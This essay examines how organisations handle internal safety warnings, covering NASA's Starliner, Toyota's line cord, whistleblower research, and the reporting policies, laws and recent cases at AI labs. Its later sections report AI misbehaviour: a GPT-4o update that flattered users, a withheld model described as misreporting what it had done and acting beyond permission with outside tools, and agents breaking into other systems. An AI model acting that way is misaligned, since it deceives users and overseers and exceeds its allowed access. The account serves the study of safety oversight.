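| Subject | Officials and the safety panel, 2024–25 | Investigation and NASA's Administrator, 2026 |
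|---|---|---|
| Tone of the meetings | Tense, but not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting" | "There was yelling in meetings" |
| Burden of proof | NASA demanded proof that a crewed return was safe | Some staff felt they had to prove it was unsafe |
| Dissent | Technical authorities had "an appropriate voice" | Programme leaders seemed "dismissive of dissenting views" |
| Senior leaders | Closely involved | Not involved enough to refocus teams on safety |

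One person told the investigators that opposing the majority was like "pushing a rock uphill". Another described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the decision came up. Technical teams felt they had too little time to study the data.

Both accounts may be partly right. The panel observed formal reviews and talked to leaders, whereas the investigators also interviewed engineers who had found it hard to be heard. Those interviews took place after the event, when people knew about the extra thruster failure and some held grudges. Jared Isaacman, the Administrator who released the findings, was also criticising decisions made under a predecessor. But the panel's view was not entirely favourable. In December 2025 it argued that NASA's failure to declare a mishap, or at least a close call, after the docking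 had made it unclear who should decide.

The dissent process seems to have contributed little during the argument. When rumours of formal dissents spread that August, officials replied that there was not yet a decision to dissent from. That is consistent with the rules, but it meant that for most of the summer people who disagreed could say so only in the meetings. The final decision was unanimous, according to NASA, and safer than what Boeing wanted. It was also easier than the choices NASA faced before the shuttle accidents, because the astronauts could stay on the station and go home in a SpaceX capsule, and the test objectives that needed a crew were already complete.

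NASA's handling of the risk before launch is more worrying. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and ground tests had shown that they could overheat beyond their approved limits. NASA accepted the risk without resolving these problems, and the investigators concluded that NASA had effectively mischaracterised how serious the danger was. The safety panel, in its otherwise favourable report, could not work out how anyone had decided to waive a backup requirement for the crew capsule's thrusters, apparently without the data to justify it. NASA's policy required technical authorities to agree to such risks, so either their agreement was not a strong enough check or the procedure did not work as intended.

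One reason may be that the people meant to resist pressure lacked information. NASA had bought Starliner largely as a service and took what investigators called a "hands-off approach" to its development, so its engineers could not object to any weakness the contractor had not shown them. NASA also wanted two companies that could carry astronauts, and now admits that this goal influenced engineering and operational decisions. Witnesses believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, a launch date was less than six months away, so raising a problem usually threatened the schedule.

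The warning system failed again after the flight. The damage cost a hundred times NASA's threshold for its most serious class of mishap, but concern for the programme's reputation influenced the decision not to declare one, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). The programme therefore first investigated itself. NASA chartered an independent team in February 2025 but did not declare the mishap until a year later. A rule that triggers an outside investigation is of little use if the people who would be investigated can decide that it doesn't apply.

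The team made 61 recommendations. In February 2026 the safety panel called for prompt declarations of mishaps and set out four conditions for effective technical authority, listed in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026): independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that four months later NASA and Boeing were still working through the investigation's findings, and that the next Starliner flight, which would carry no crew, was possibly as much as a year away.

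### The cord at Toyota

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker can trigger a stop without having to prove there is a problem. Someone who notices a loose part pulls a cord above the line, which lights up a board and plays a tune. A team leader comes over to help while the car keeps moving towards the end of that work area. The line stops automatically when the car gets there, unless they have fixed the problem and the leader has cancelled the alarm.

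In most organisations, work continues until somebody persuades a manager to stop it. When a worker pulls the cord, the line stops unless the leader deals with the problem, and no manager can filter the concern before it takes effect. Pulling the cord is also an ordinary part of the job, so it is less like an accusation than a memo to a vice president would be.

The best-known evidence comes from a factory in Fremont, California. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. It reopened two years later as a joint venture under Toyota's management, with the cord installed and many of the same workers. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), Womack, Jones and Roos reported 45 assembly defects per 100 cars there, the same as at Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. A conventional General Motors plant in Massachusetts had 130.

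Toyota's cord, which workers pull to stop the line, is one of the few designs that have been followed by a measured improvement in the product. But Toyota had also changed its training, team organisation, supplier relationships and treatment of workers, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the cord. Workers who expect a manager to shout at them for stopping the line will not pull the cord.

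The cord works partly because false alarms waste little time. Most pulls take a minute of a team leader's time, and even a full stop may last only a few minutes. By Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning, one person's "yes" should then be enough. The same arrangement would be harder to justify for a product launch unless the first stop were short.

The cord also catches only problems that a worker can see on the line. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a US criminal investigation, and admitted misleading customers about defects that could make cars accelerate unintentionally. These problems lay in the design of pedals and floor mats and in the company's dealings with the public and regulators, so factory workers could not have flagged them by pulling the cord.

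### When people take a warning outside

When internal routes fail, employees can go to a regulator, a lawyer or the press. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how this happens in 30 cases chosen at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported on, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives.

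Fifteen of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem to someone inside the organisation. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had gone to someone outside. This fits the idea that people go public after internal routes fail, although the other half went outside first. In at least 40 per cent of cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on a report.

Organisations retaliated against between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers. Beri and Baker give a range because some cases were unclear for lack of information, and they count these as "no" for the lower figure and "yes" for the higher one. The most common forms of retaliation were harassment and unfair dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half the group.

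These percentages don't give the odds for an ordinary employee. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, leans towards famous cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded. Even in a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 known cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 39 to 73 per cent. Like accident inquiries, the sample leaves out warnings that managers quickly acted on, so it can't show how often internal reporting works. Only 13 per cent of these whistleblowers sought anonymity, but people who stay anonymous are less likely to appear on such a list.

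Reporting outside the company can overcome all three failures, because a regulator may hear the concern in full and have the power to overrule the company. But this happens late, and the person who reports suffers greatly for it. The regulator can also become a new bottleneck. Beri and Baker note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, received nearly 25,000 tips in 2024, and cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people sift them. Each of those people would have to sift two or three tips every working day, before any investigation begins. Beri and Baker recommend that a government office for AI whistleblowers have enough staff to process the tips it receives, along with rewards, protection and a way to report anonymously.

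## What routes do AI labs offer for raising a safety concern?

Among the large AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on how staff can raise safety concerns. Both let people report anonymously and forbid retaliation. An OpenAI engineer can report almost any danger from a product, but the company promises only to check that the right people are making the decision. Anthropic promises to investigate the reports it accepts, but accepts only those about possible breaches of one particular policy.

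### OpenAI's review of safety concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. It separates *misconduct*, which mostly means breaking the law or company rules, from *AI safety concerns*. A safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The stop-button problem would qualify, and the engineer could raise it without accusing anyone.

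If someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks that whoever takes the case has no conflict of interest, then gathers documents and interviews people. It normally sends an update within 30 days.

OpenAI instead gives a safety concern a review, which it expressly does not consider a formal investigation. The reviewers ask whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, the decision with "sufficient information". OpenAI sets no deadline for this review and mentions no check for conflicts of interest.

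OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns with their managers and colleagues in the normal course of work, and expects managers to escalate them promptly. Employees who can't resolve a concern this way, or would rather not try, can go directly to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. Compliance can reply through the line without learning the sender's identity, so the sender can still answer questions and hear that the review has ended.

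Compliance then discusses the concern with experts in the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, or pass it to one of three places:

- Senior leadership can change the decision but may have made it in the first place.
- The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, assesses evidence about severe risks and recommends safeguards. Management can reject its advice.
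- The Safety and Security Committee consists of members of OpenAI's board. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

Only the board committee could overrule the executives, and the policy gives employees no right to have a concern sent there. But the route should survive a reorganisation better than a director's promise to look into something, because Compliance keeps track of each concern even when other people change jobs.

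The reviewers' question is a good way to find warnings that get lost on the way up. Asking it before Challenger's launch would have revealed that the top officials did not know the engineers had objected. Asking it in 2016 would have revealed that the 737 MAX's chief project engineer did not know MCAS relied on one sensor.

This route is much less useful once the right person has heard a warning and rejected it. Compliance can then find that the decision had "appropriate stakeholder involvement" and close the matter. OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is often true, and no company could reopen every decision someone dislikes. But Boisjoly stayed silent for similar reasons at the end of the call the night before Challenger's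 launch.

Independent experts may also be hard to find. Only a few people may understand the safety tests for a new model, and some of them will have helped to plan its launch.

OpenAI's distinction between misconduct and safety concerns could also cause trouble. If a team deliberately skips a required test, OpenAI investigates it as misconduct, but if the team forgot the test, or the test was never good enough, the concern gets only a review. An engineer who notices a missing result usually can't know which happened. Reporting it as possible misconduct brings deadlines and an investigator, but it also turns a question about a product into an accusation against colleagues, which many people would avoid.

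OpenAI's staff are allowed to report concerns to government authorities without telling the company. They must keep trade secrets confidential except in disclosures that the law protects. An employee who shows internal test results to an independent safety organisation to get a second opinion may be breaking the rules, because the organisation is not a government authority. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute.

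### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its scaling policy

Anthropic (2026) describes three main channels that its staff can use to raise safety concerns. These are an emergency alert system for reporting harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for concerns and suggested improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. This policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or sabotages its developers' work.

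The stop-button engineer would probably have to use the forum, since an agent that keeps deleting a customer's files for a few extra seconds is not a catastrophe in this sense. Anthropic's public description of the forum includes no duty to answer the concerns raised there.

The anonymous channel has much more detailed rules, which Anthropic first published in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, describes that version in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff filed reports through a NAVEX system, and the reports went to the *Responsible Scaling Officer*, who was responsible for carrying out the scaling policy. The officer was then Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president.

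Anthropic released a revised version of the policy to staff in February 2026 and to the public on 24 March. According to Anthropic (2026), it added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations. An employee who isn't sure whether something breaks the policy can ask before filing a report. This should help with the early, ambiguous warnings that people tend to keep to themselves. But if an informal answer ends the matter, there may be no record that anyone raised the concern.

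Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to give staff a choice of recipients for their reports, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, though not necessarily one from outside the company. Anthropic also commits to investigating reports promptly, correcting any problems it confirms, and keeping a record of each report and the findings.

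The board gets quarterly updates on all these reports, including those investigators could not substantiate, so directors can notice if Anthropic has dismissed several reports about the same team. If investigators confirm a report that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, and it may tell the public.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions about developing and releasing models. The officer will understand a technical report quickly, but may have to judge a complaint about a decision they approved. Employees can go to the other executive instead, but that executive presumably still works for the chief executive, who approves the company's main risk assessments together with the officer.

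### When a dangerous decision breaks no rule

The larger limitation of Anthropic's channel is that employees can use it only to report a breach. Until February 2026, the scaling policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, regardless of what its competitors did. The rewritten policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic's safety goals are now public targets and "not hard commitments".

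The chief executive and the officer also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An employee may think they have badly underestimated a danger, but if the right people wrote the assessment and approved it in the right order, there may be no violation to report, however dangerous the release is.

That employee may do better by commenting on one of Anthropic's *Risk Reports*. The company publishes these every three to six months to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. Before approving a report, Anthropic asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence. Their feedback goes with the draft to the chief executive and the officer, and later to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that can choose most of the directors.

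An objection can therefore accompany the document it criticises, as it does under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence procedure. Unlike that procedure, Anthropic's policy does not require a written answer, and the company's directors normally see the feedback only after the executives have decided. As an exception, both the board and the trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks.

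Growth has already affected this route. Anthropic used to share the complete reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Since July 2026 the required minimum has been 200 employees, and other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some information and the company's "ongoing growth". Two hundred people would have been two-thirds of its staff in late 2023 but were less than 4 per cent in September 2026.

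Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But Anthropic also relies on people who read the complete version to object if the public version leaves out too much. In some cases, the judgement about whether too much was left out determines whether an outside reviewer must examine the report. The company now has fewer people who could notice a serious omission.

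### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

In December 2025 AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had published either no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. The comparison did not include Microsoft.

A company without a public policy may still have a good channel for raising concerns. US law requires publicly traded companies, such as Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to accept anonymous staff complaints about accounting. But outsiders, including people considering a job at the company, can't tell whether an engineer's warning about a model would reach someone who understands it, or whether that person could delay a launch.

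### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for AI lab employees who want to raise a safety concern. It requires *large frontier developers*, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained very large models, to give certain employees an anonymous way to report. The employee must believe in good faith that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

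Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. It must also give officers and directors summaries of the reports and its responses at least once a quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that an officer or director whom the employee has accused does not receive these summaries. Greenberg Traurig adds that companies must explain these rights to staff in writing every year.

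For the concerns it covers, the law fills two gaps in OpenAI's policy. The engineer gets regular updates, and the directors hear about the concern even if Compliance would not have passed it on.

But the law covers few people and few concerns. It defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), so an engineer on a product team who comes across a danger by accident may not be covered. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Either of the MAX crashes would have met that threshold, but the stop button and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian would not.

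Early warnings are especially hard to judge against this threshold. An engineer who sees three odd results in 200 runs can't tell from them whether the worst case is a few lost files or something far bigger, and often raises the concern to find out. Someone who reports a danger that turns out to fall below the threshold may still have acted in good faith, but a cautious person could decide not to risk reporting it.

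### New York, Congress and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally had a section protecting employees and contractors. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) that removed the employee protections (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

The act still requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. This requirement does not cover concerns about incidents that have not yet happened. The loss of the employee section may matter less than it seems, because New York's general whistleblower law, unlike those of most states, protects employees even if what they report is not a violation of the law.

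The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass these proposals.

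The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group of people, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders as well as current staff. OpenAI repeats this list in an appendix for EU countries. Organisations have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. The directive can also protect people who go to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when they have already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, or when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports that a company has broken the act, so an employee's concern must still involve a possible breach of EU law.

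The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the questions that researchers on silence ask. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that people actually use. It also mentions telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who inform the authorities. These are examples of what a company might do, not requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

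### No answer before the launch

The stop-button engineer has two weeks. The published policies and laws set these time limits:

| Rules | Acknowledgement | News for the person who reported | News for directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Two business days (a target) | Normally within 30 days | Audit committee, if serious enough |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | No limit given | When the review ends | Safety committee, if Compliance escalates |
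| Anthropic's scaling policy | No limit given | No limit given | Quarterly; promptly if confirmed and material |
| California's SB 53 | No limit given | Monthly | Quarterly |
| EU whistleblower directive | Seven days | Within three months | Not required |

None of these rules guarantees a decision within two weeks or delays a launch while someone considers the concern. A product built in seven weeks, as Codex was, could go from first line of code to release between two quarterly reports to the board. People may handle an urgent report in a day, but the speed depends on who receives it and how busy they are, and rapid growth puts pressure on both.

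The legal time limits suit investigations of past wrongdoing, where a few weeks rarely make much difference, but a warning about a launch loses most of its value once the launch happens.

### What insiders want from a channel

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not illegal. They asked for an anonymous process through which staff could reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

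The companies partly meet that standard. Both have anonymous channels, and OpenAI explicitly allows reports to regulators. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. But reports normally reach the board through executives or Compliance, and neither policy provides an independent expert body to which staff can take confidential evidence. Anthropic plans to let outside reviewers read its Risk Reports, but it chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval.

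Thirteen people felt strongly enough to sign a public letter, but their views don't show what most staff think. AIWI has set up an anonymous survey, approved by Coventry University's ethics board, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI asks whether they know about the channels for raising concerns, what keeps them from speaking up and how their company evaluates concerns, and it plans to publish a report.

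People choose whether to take the survey, so its results may over-represent those with a grievance and miss those who are most frightened. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare or rank the companies. This should make people more willing to answer, but it also means the results won't show which company's reporting channel works best.

Some insiders may have good reason to be wary of internal channels. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that whistleblowers had first reported internally in 75 per cent of successful cases in 2021, and in 95 per cent of the retaliation cases that the commission documented. If both figures described the same group, retaliation would be about six times as common among people who had reported internally first as among those who had not.

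Successful tips and retaliation cases can involve different people and years, so they probably don't describe the same group. A company also can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The comparison is therefore a reason to make internal channels safer, but a weak guide to the danger an AI engineer faces.

### Numbers that nobody publishes

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, backed by more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. The campaign rates companies on how open they are about their reporting systems. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its policy. OpenAI did this in October 2024, after that year's scandals. Anthropic did so in December 2025, without such pressure, according to AIWI. Level 2 requires a company to publish how much people use the system and with what results. No AI company had reached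 it by the end of 2025.

These ratings measure openness, not quality. A company could publish a poor policy and score higher than one that keeps a good policy private.

As a first step, Anthropic has committed to monitoring its reporting system and having people inside and outside the company review it. It once informally shared some information about the system's use as part of a review with the AI evaluator METR. About once a year, an outside party must also check whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. But that check doesn't cover whether the decisions were right, so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic investigated every report on time without examining whether the investigators missed a danger.

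Neither company's policy commits it to publishing how many safety concerns it receives, what share are anonymous, or how long people wait for an answer. Outsiders also don't know how often OpenAI's Compliance team has sent a concern to the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. They can't see whether any concern has changed a launch, or how many people later complained of retaliation. Anthropic's directors should know some of this from their quarterly updates.

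Even a rough total of reports would be informative. At NAVEX's median rate, a company with Anthropic's 5,300 staff would receive about 87 reports a year of all kinds, so a total of five would look suspiciously low. A high total would be harder to interpret without the outcomes of those reports.

A reasonable objection to publishing such figures is that colleagues might guess who made a safety report if the company received only two that quarter. Yearly totals would reduce that risk, and the company could give outcomes in broad groups, such as "changed the decision", "reached the board" and "no action, with reasons".

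## What has happened to warnings raised inside AI companies?

AI companies don't publish how many concerns they receive or what they do about them, so outsiders have to rely on individual cases. The best documented ones come from OpenAI. In two cases, managers heard the concern and decided against it. In a third, the company stopped a release because of the concern, and in a fourth, it dismissed three people who worked on safety.

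### The update that "felt" slightly off

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

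Before each launch, experienced staff at OpenAI talk to the new model in what they informally call "vibe checks". Before this update, some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. The launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Results from the tests OpenAI did run generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

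OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions but decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". The concern reached the people making the decision and they overruled it, but it was weakly expressed, as an impression of a problem that had been neither named nor measured. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake seemed to be letting automated tests and the user trial overrule the vibe checks.

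The user trial was especially poor evidence against the testers' concerns, because people often like being flattered. As an invented example, suppose the testers' remarks imply a 20 per cent chance that something is wrong. If a flattering model does well in user trials 90 per cent of the time and a sound one 80 per cent of the time, a good result raises that chance to 22 per cent. When users like the fault itself, their approval can't show that it is absent.

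OpenAI's tests also missed a problem that, like the danger from MCAS, came from a combination of factors. Several changes had each looked beneficial alone, including one that trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI promised to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. That would shift the burden of proof away from the person raising the concern, which neither Thiokol's engineers nor the analysts who studied the foam strike on Columbia managed to do.

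OpenAI is the only source for this account, and it has not disclosed how many testers objected, to whom, or who made the decision. Hindsight may also make the testers' remarks look more significant than they were. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. If testers thought most of them felt slightly off, managers would have learned little from the comment. OpenAI could also reverse this decision within days, so launching despite some doubt was easier to defend than it would be for a rocket.

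### An account that some staff wanted to report

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had known about the shooter's ChatGPT account since the previous June. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged conversations about gun violence, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

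OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for reporting it to the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. OpenAI later changed its criteria and said it would report the same account under the new ones.

The company overruled its employees here too. They spoke up, people with authority heard them, and the company applied a rule with a high threshold. A better channel to the top would have made little difference. But the word "imminent" matters, because an early warning almost by definition concerns something that isn't imminent yet.

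The rule was meant to prevent needless police reports. If staff flagged 1,000 similar accounts a year and one belonged to a future attacker, reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who were never going to hurt anyone, some of them writing fiction or in distress. Outsiders don't know the real numbers, so they can't tell how unusual this account looked in June 2025. They also can't know whether a report would have prevented the attack. Still, the employees who wanted to call the police were judging one person's conversations, while the rule had to work for every account. An organisation that decides such cases by rule needs a way for the staff who read them to argue that the rule doesn't fit a particular case.

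### A model that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission. At times it turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that OpenAI had earlier described the model as "state-of-the-art" in areas including software engineering and science, so the company was giving up a product it could have sold.

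There are several possible reasons why Astra's testers succeeded where GPT-4o's had failed. They had tests designed for the behaviour that worried them and a direct comparison with the previous model. The person explaining the results to the public ran safety for the whole company. OpenAI also had something else to launch. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), it released GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at its annual conference the day after the announcement. And AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, which had made the danger much easier to imagine.

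Any of these could have been decisive. The testers also had measurements, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a launch on a tester's judgement alone, as it promised in 2025.

It is also unclear how much disagreement there was. If Jain's team ran the tests and everyone accepted the results, a routine check worked as intended. That is valuable, but it is not the same as a junior researcher persuading a reluctant executive. Keeping a model from the public also leaves some danger, because staff may still use it inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it".

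### Three dismissals

On 1 October, three days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment.

OpenAI told reporters that an investigation had confirmed that three safety researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In a statement to CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*), it also alleged a pattern of misconduct. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns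 or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say publicly what each person had done.

The three gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each describes a different situation:

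- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote elsewhere that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. The letter describes him consulting his managers, board members and senior executives, and removing sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
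- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking a story about new AI designs to The Information. They wrote that they had heard rumours about a memo to the board, but that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Whether this was retaliation depends on OpenAI's reasons, and nobody outside the company has seen the investigation. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". All three had posted about the dangers of AI in the weeks before they were dismissed. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

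Public criticism alone is unlikely to explain the dismissals, though. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public letter about slowing AI development that summer, and there is no sign that the company dismissed anyone for signing it. OpenAI also had a legitimate interest in controlling information about an attack on another company. Still, both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. In those conditions, an employee can act in good faith and still do something a manager later considers a serious breach.

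Vague rules are most dangerous for people who carry concerns between organisations. Part of Korbak's and Balesni's work was to amplify such concerns. An evaluator such as METR can add evidence and standing that an employee could not provide alone, but it needs non-public information to do so. OpenAI's published policy does not clearly allow employees to share that information with an independent group.

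The researchers' main complaint is that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and work in ways that were normal until the dismissals, and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Dismissals could cause this fear even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, as with Morrison and Milliken's dissenter who missed a promotion. A company can reduce the fear by explaining what the person did wrong, but privacy and legal risk often prevent it from saying much.

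The claim about fear comes from people who had just lost their jobs, and no survey supports it. OpenAI employees kept talking to journalists that autumn, but mostly anonymously, whereas Korbak and Balesni had posted under their own names in September.

In the letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to keep a promise that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also ask it not to build models whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had described the ability to monitor models' reasoning as "fragile", so management was not denying the technical danger.

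### When employees speak together

An employee who complains alone may get a reputation as a troublemaker. It is much harder to dismiss hundreds of people as troublemakers, and each of them can see that the others are worried too.

On 28 July 2026 employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and by September there were more than 1,300.

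Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that other senior executives did too. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within a day or so, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asked for the means to slow down if necessary and did not demand that any company stop a particular project. Employees could therefore sign without defying their bosses, which probably helped the letter attract so many names but makes it weak evidence that employees can oppose management safely.

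The 394 signatories from OpenAI were less than a tenth of the company, if it had about 4,500 people at the time. The others may have disagreed, not seen the letter in time or preferred not to sign, so an executive can't learn what most staff think by counting signatures.

The letter amplified a concern in an unusual way, because the employees took a concern their leaders largely shared to a government that could act on all the companies at once. No single executive can end a race between companies. If Anthropic slows down and its competitors don't, it may lose customers without making the world much safer, so even an executive who fully agrees with a concern may decide not to act on it.

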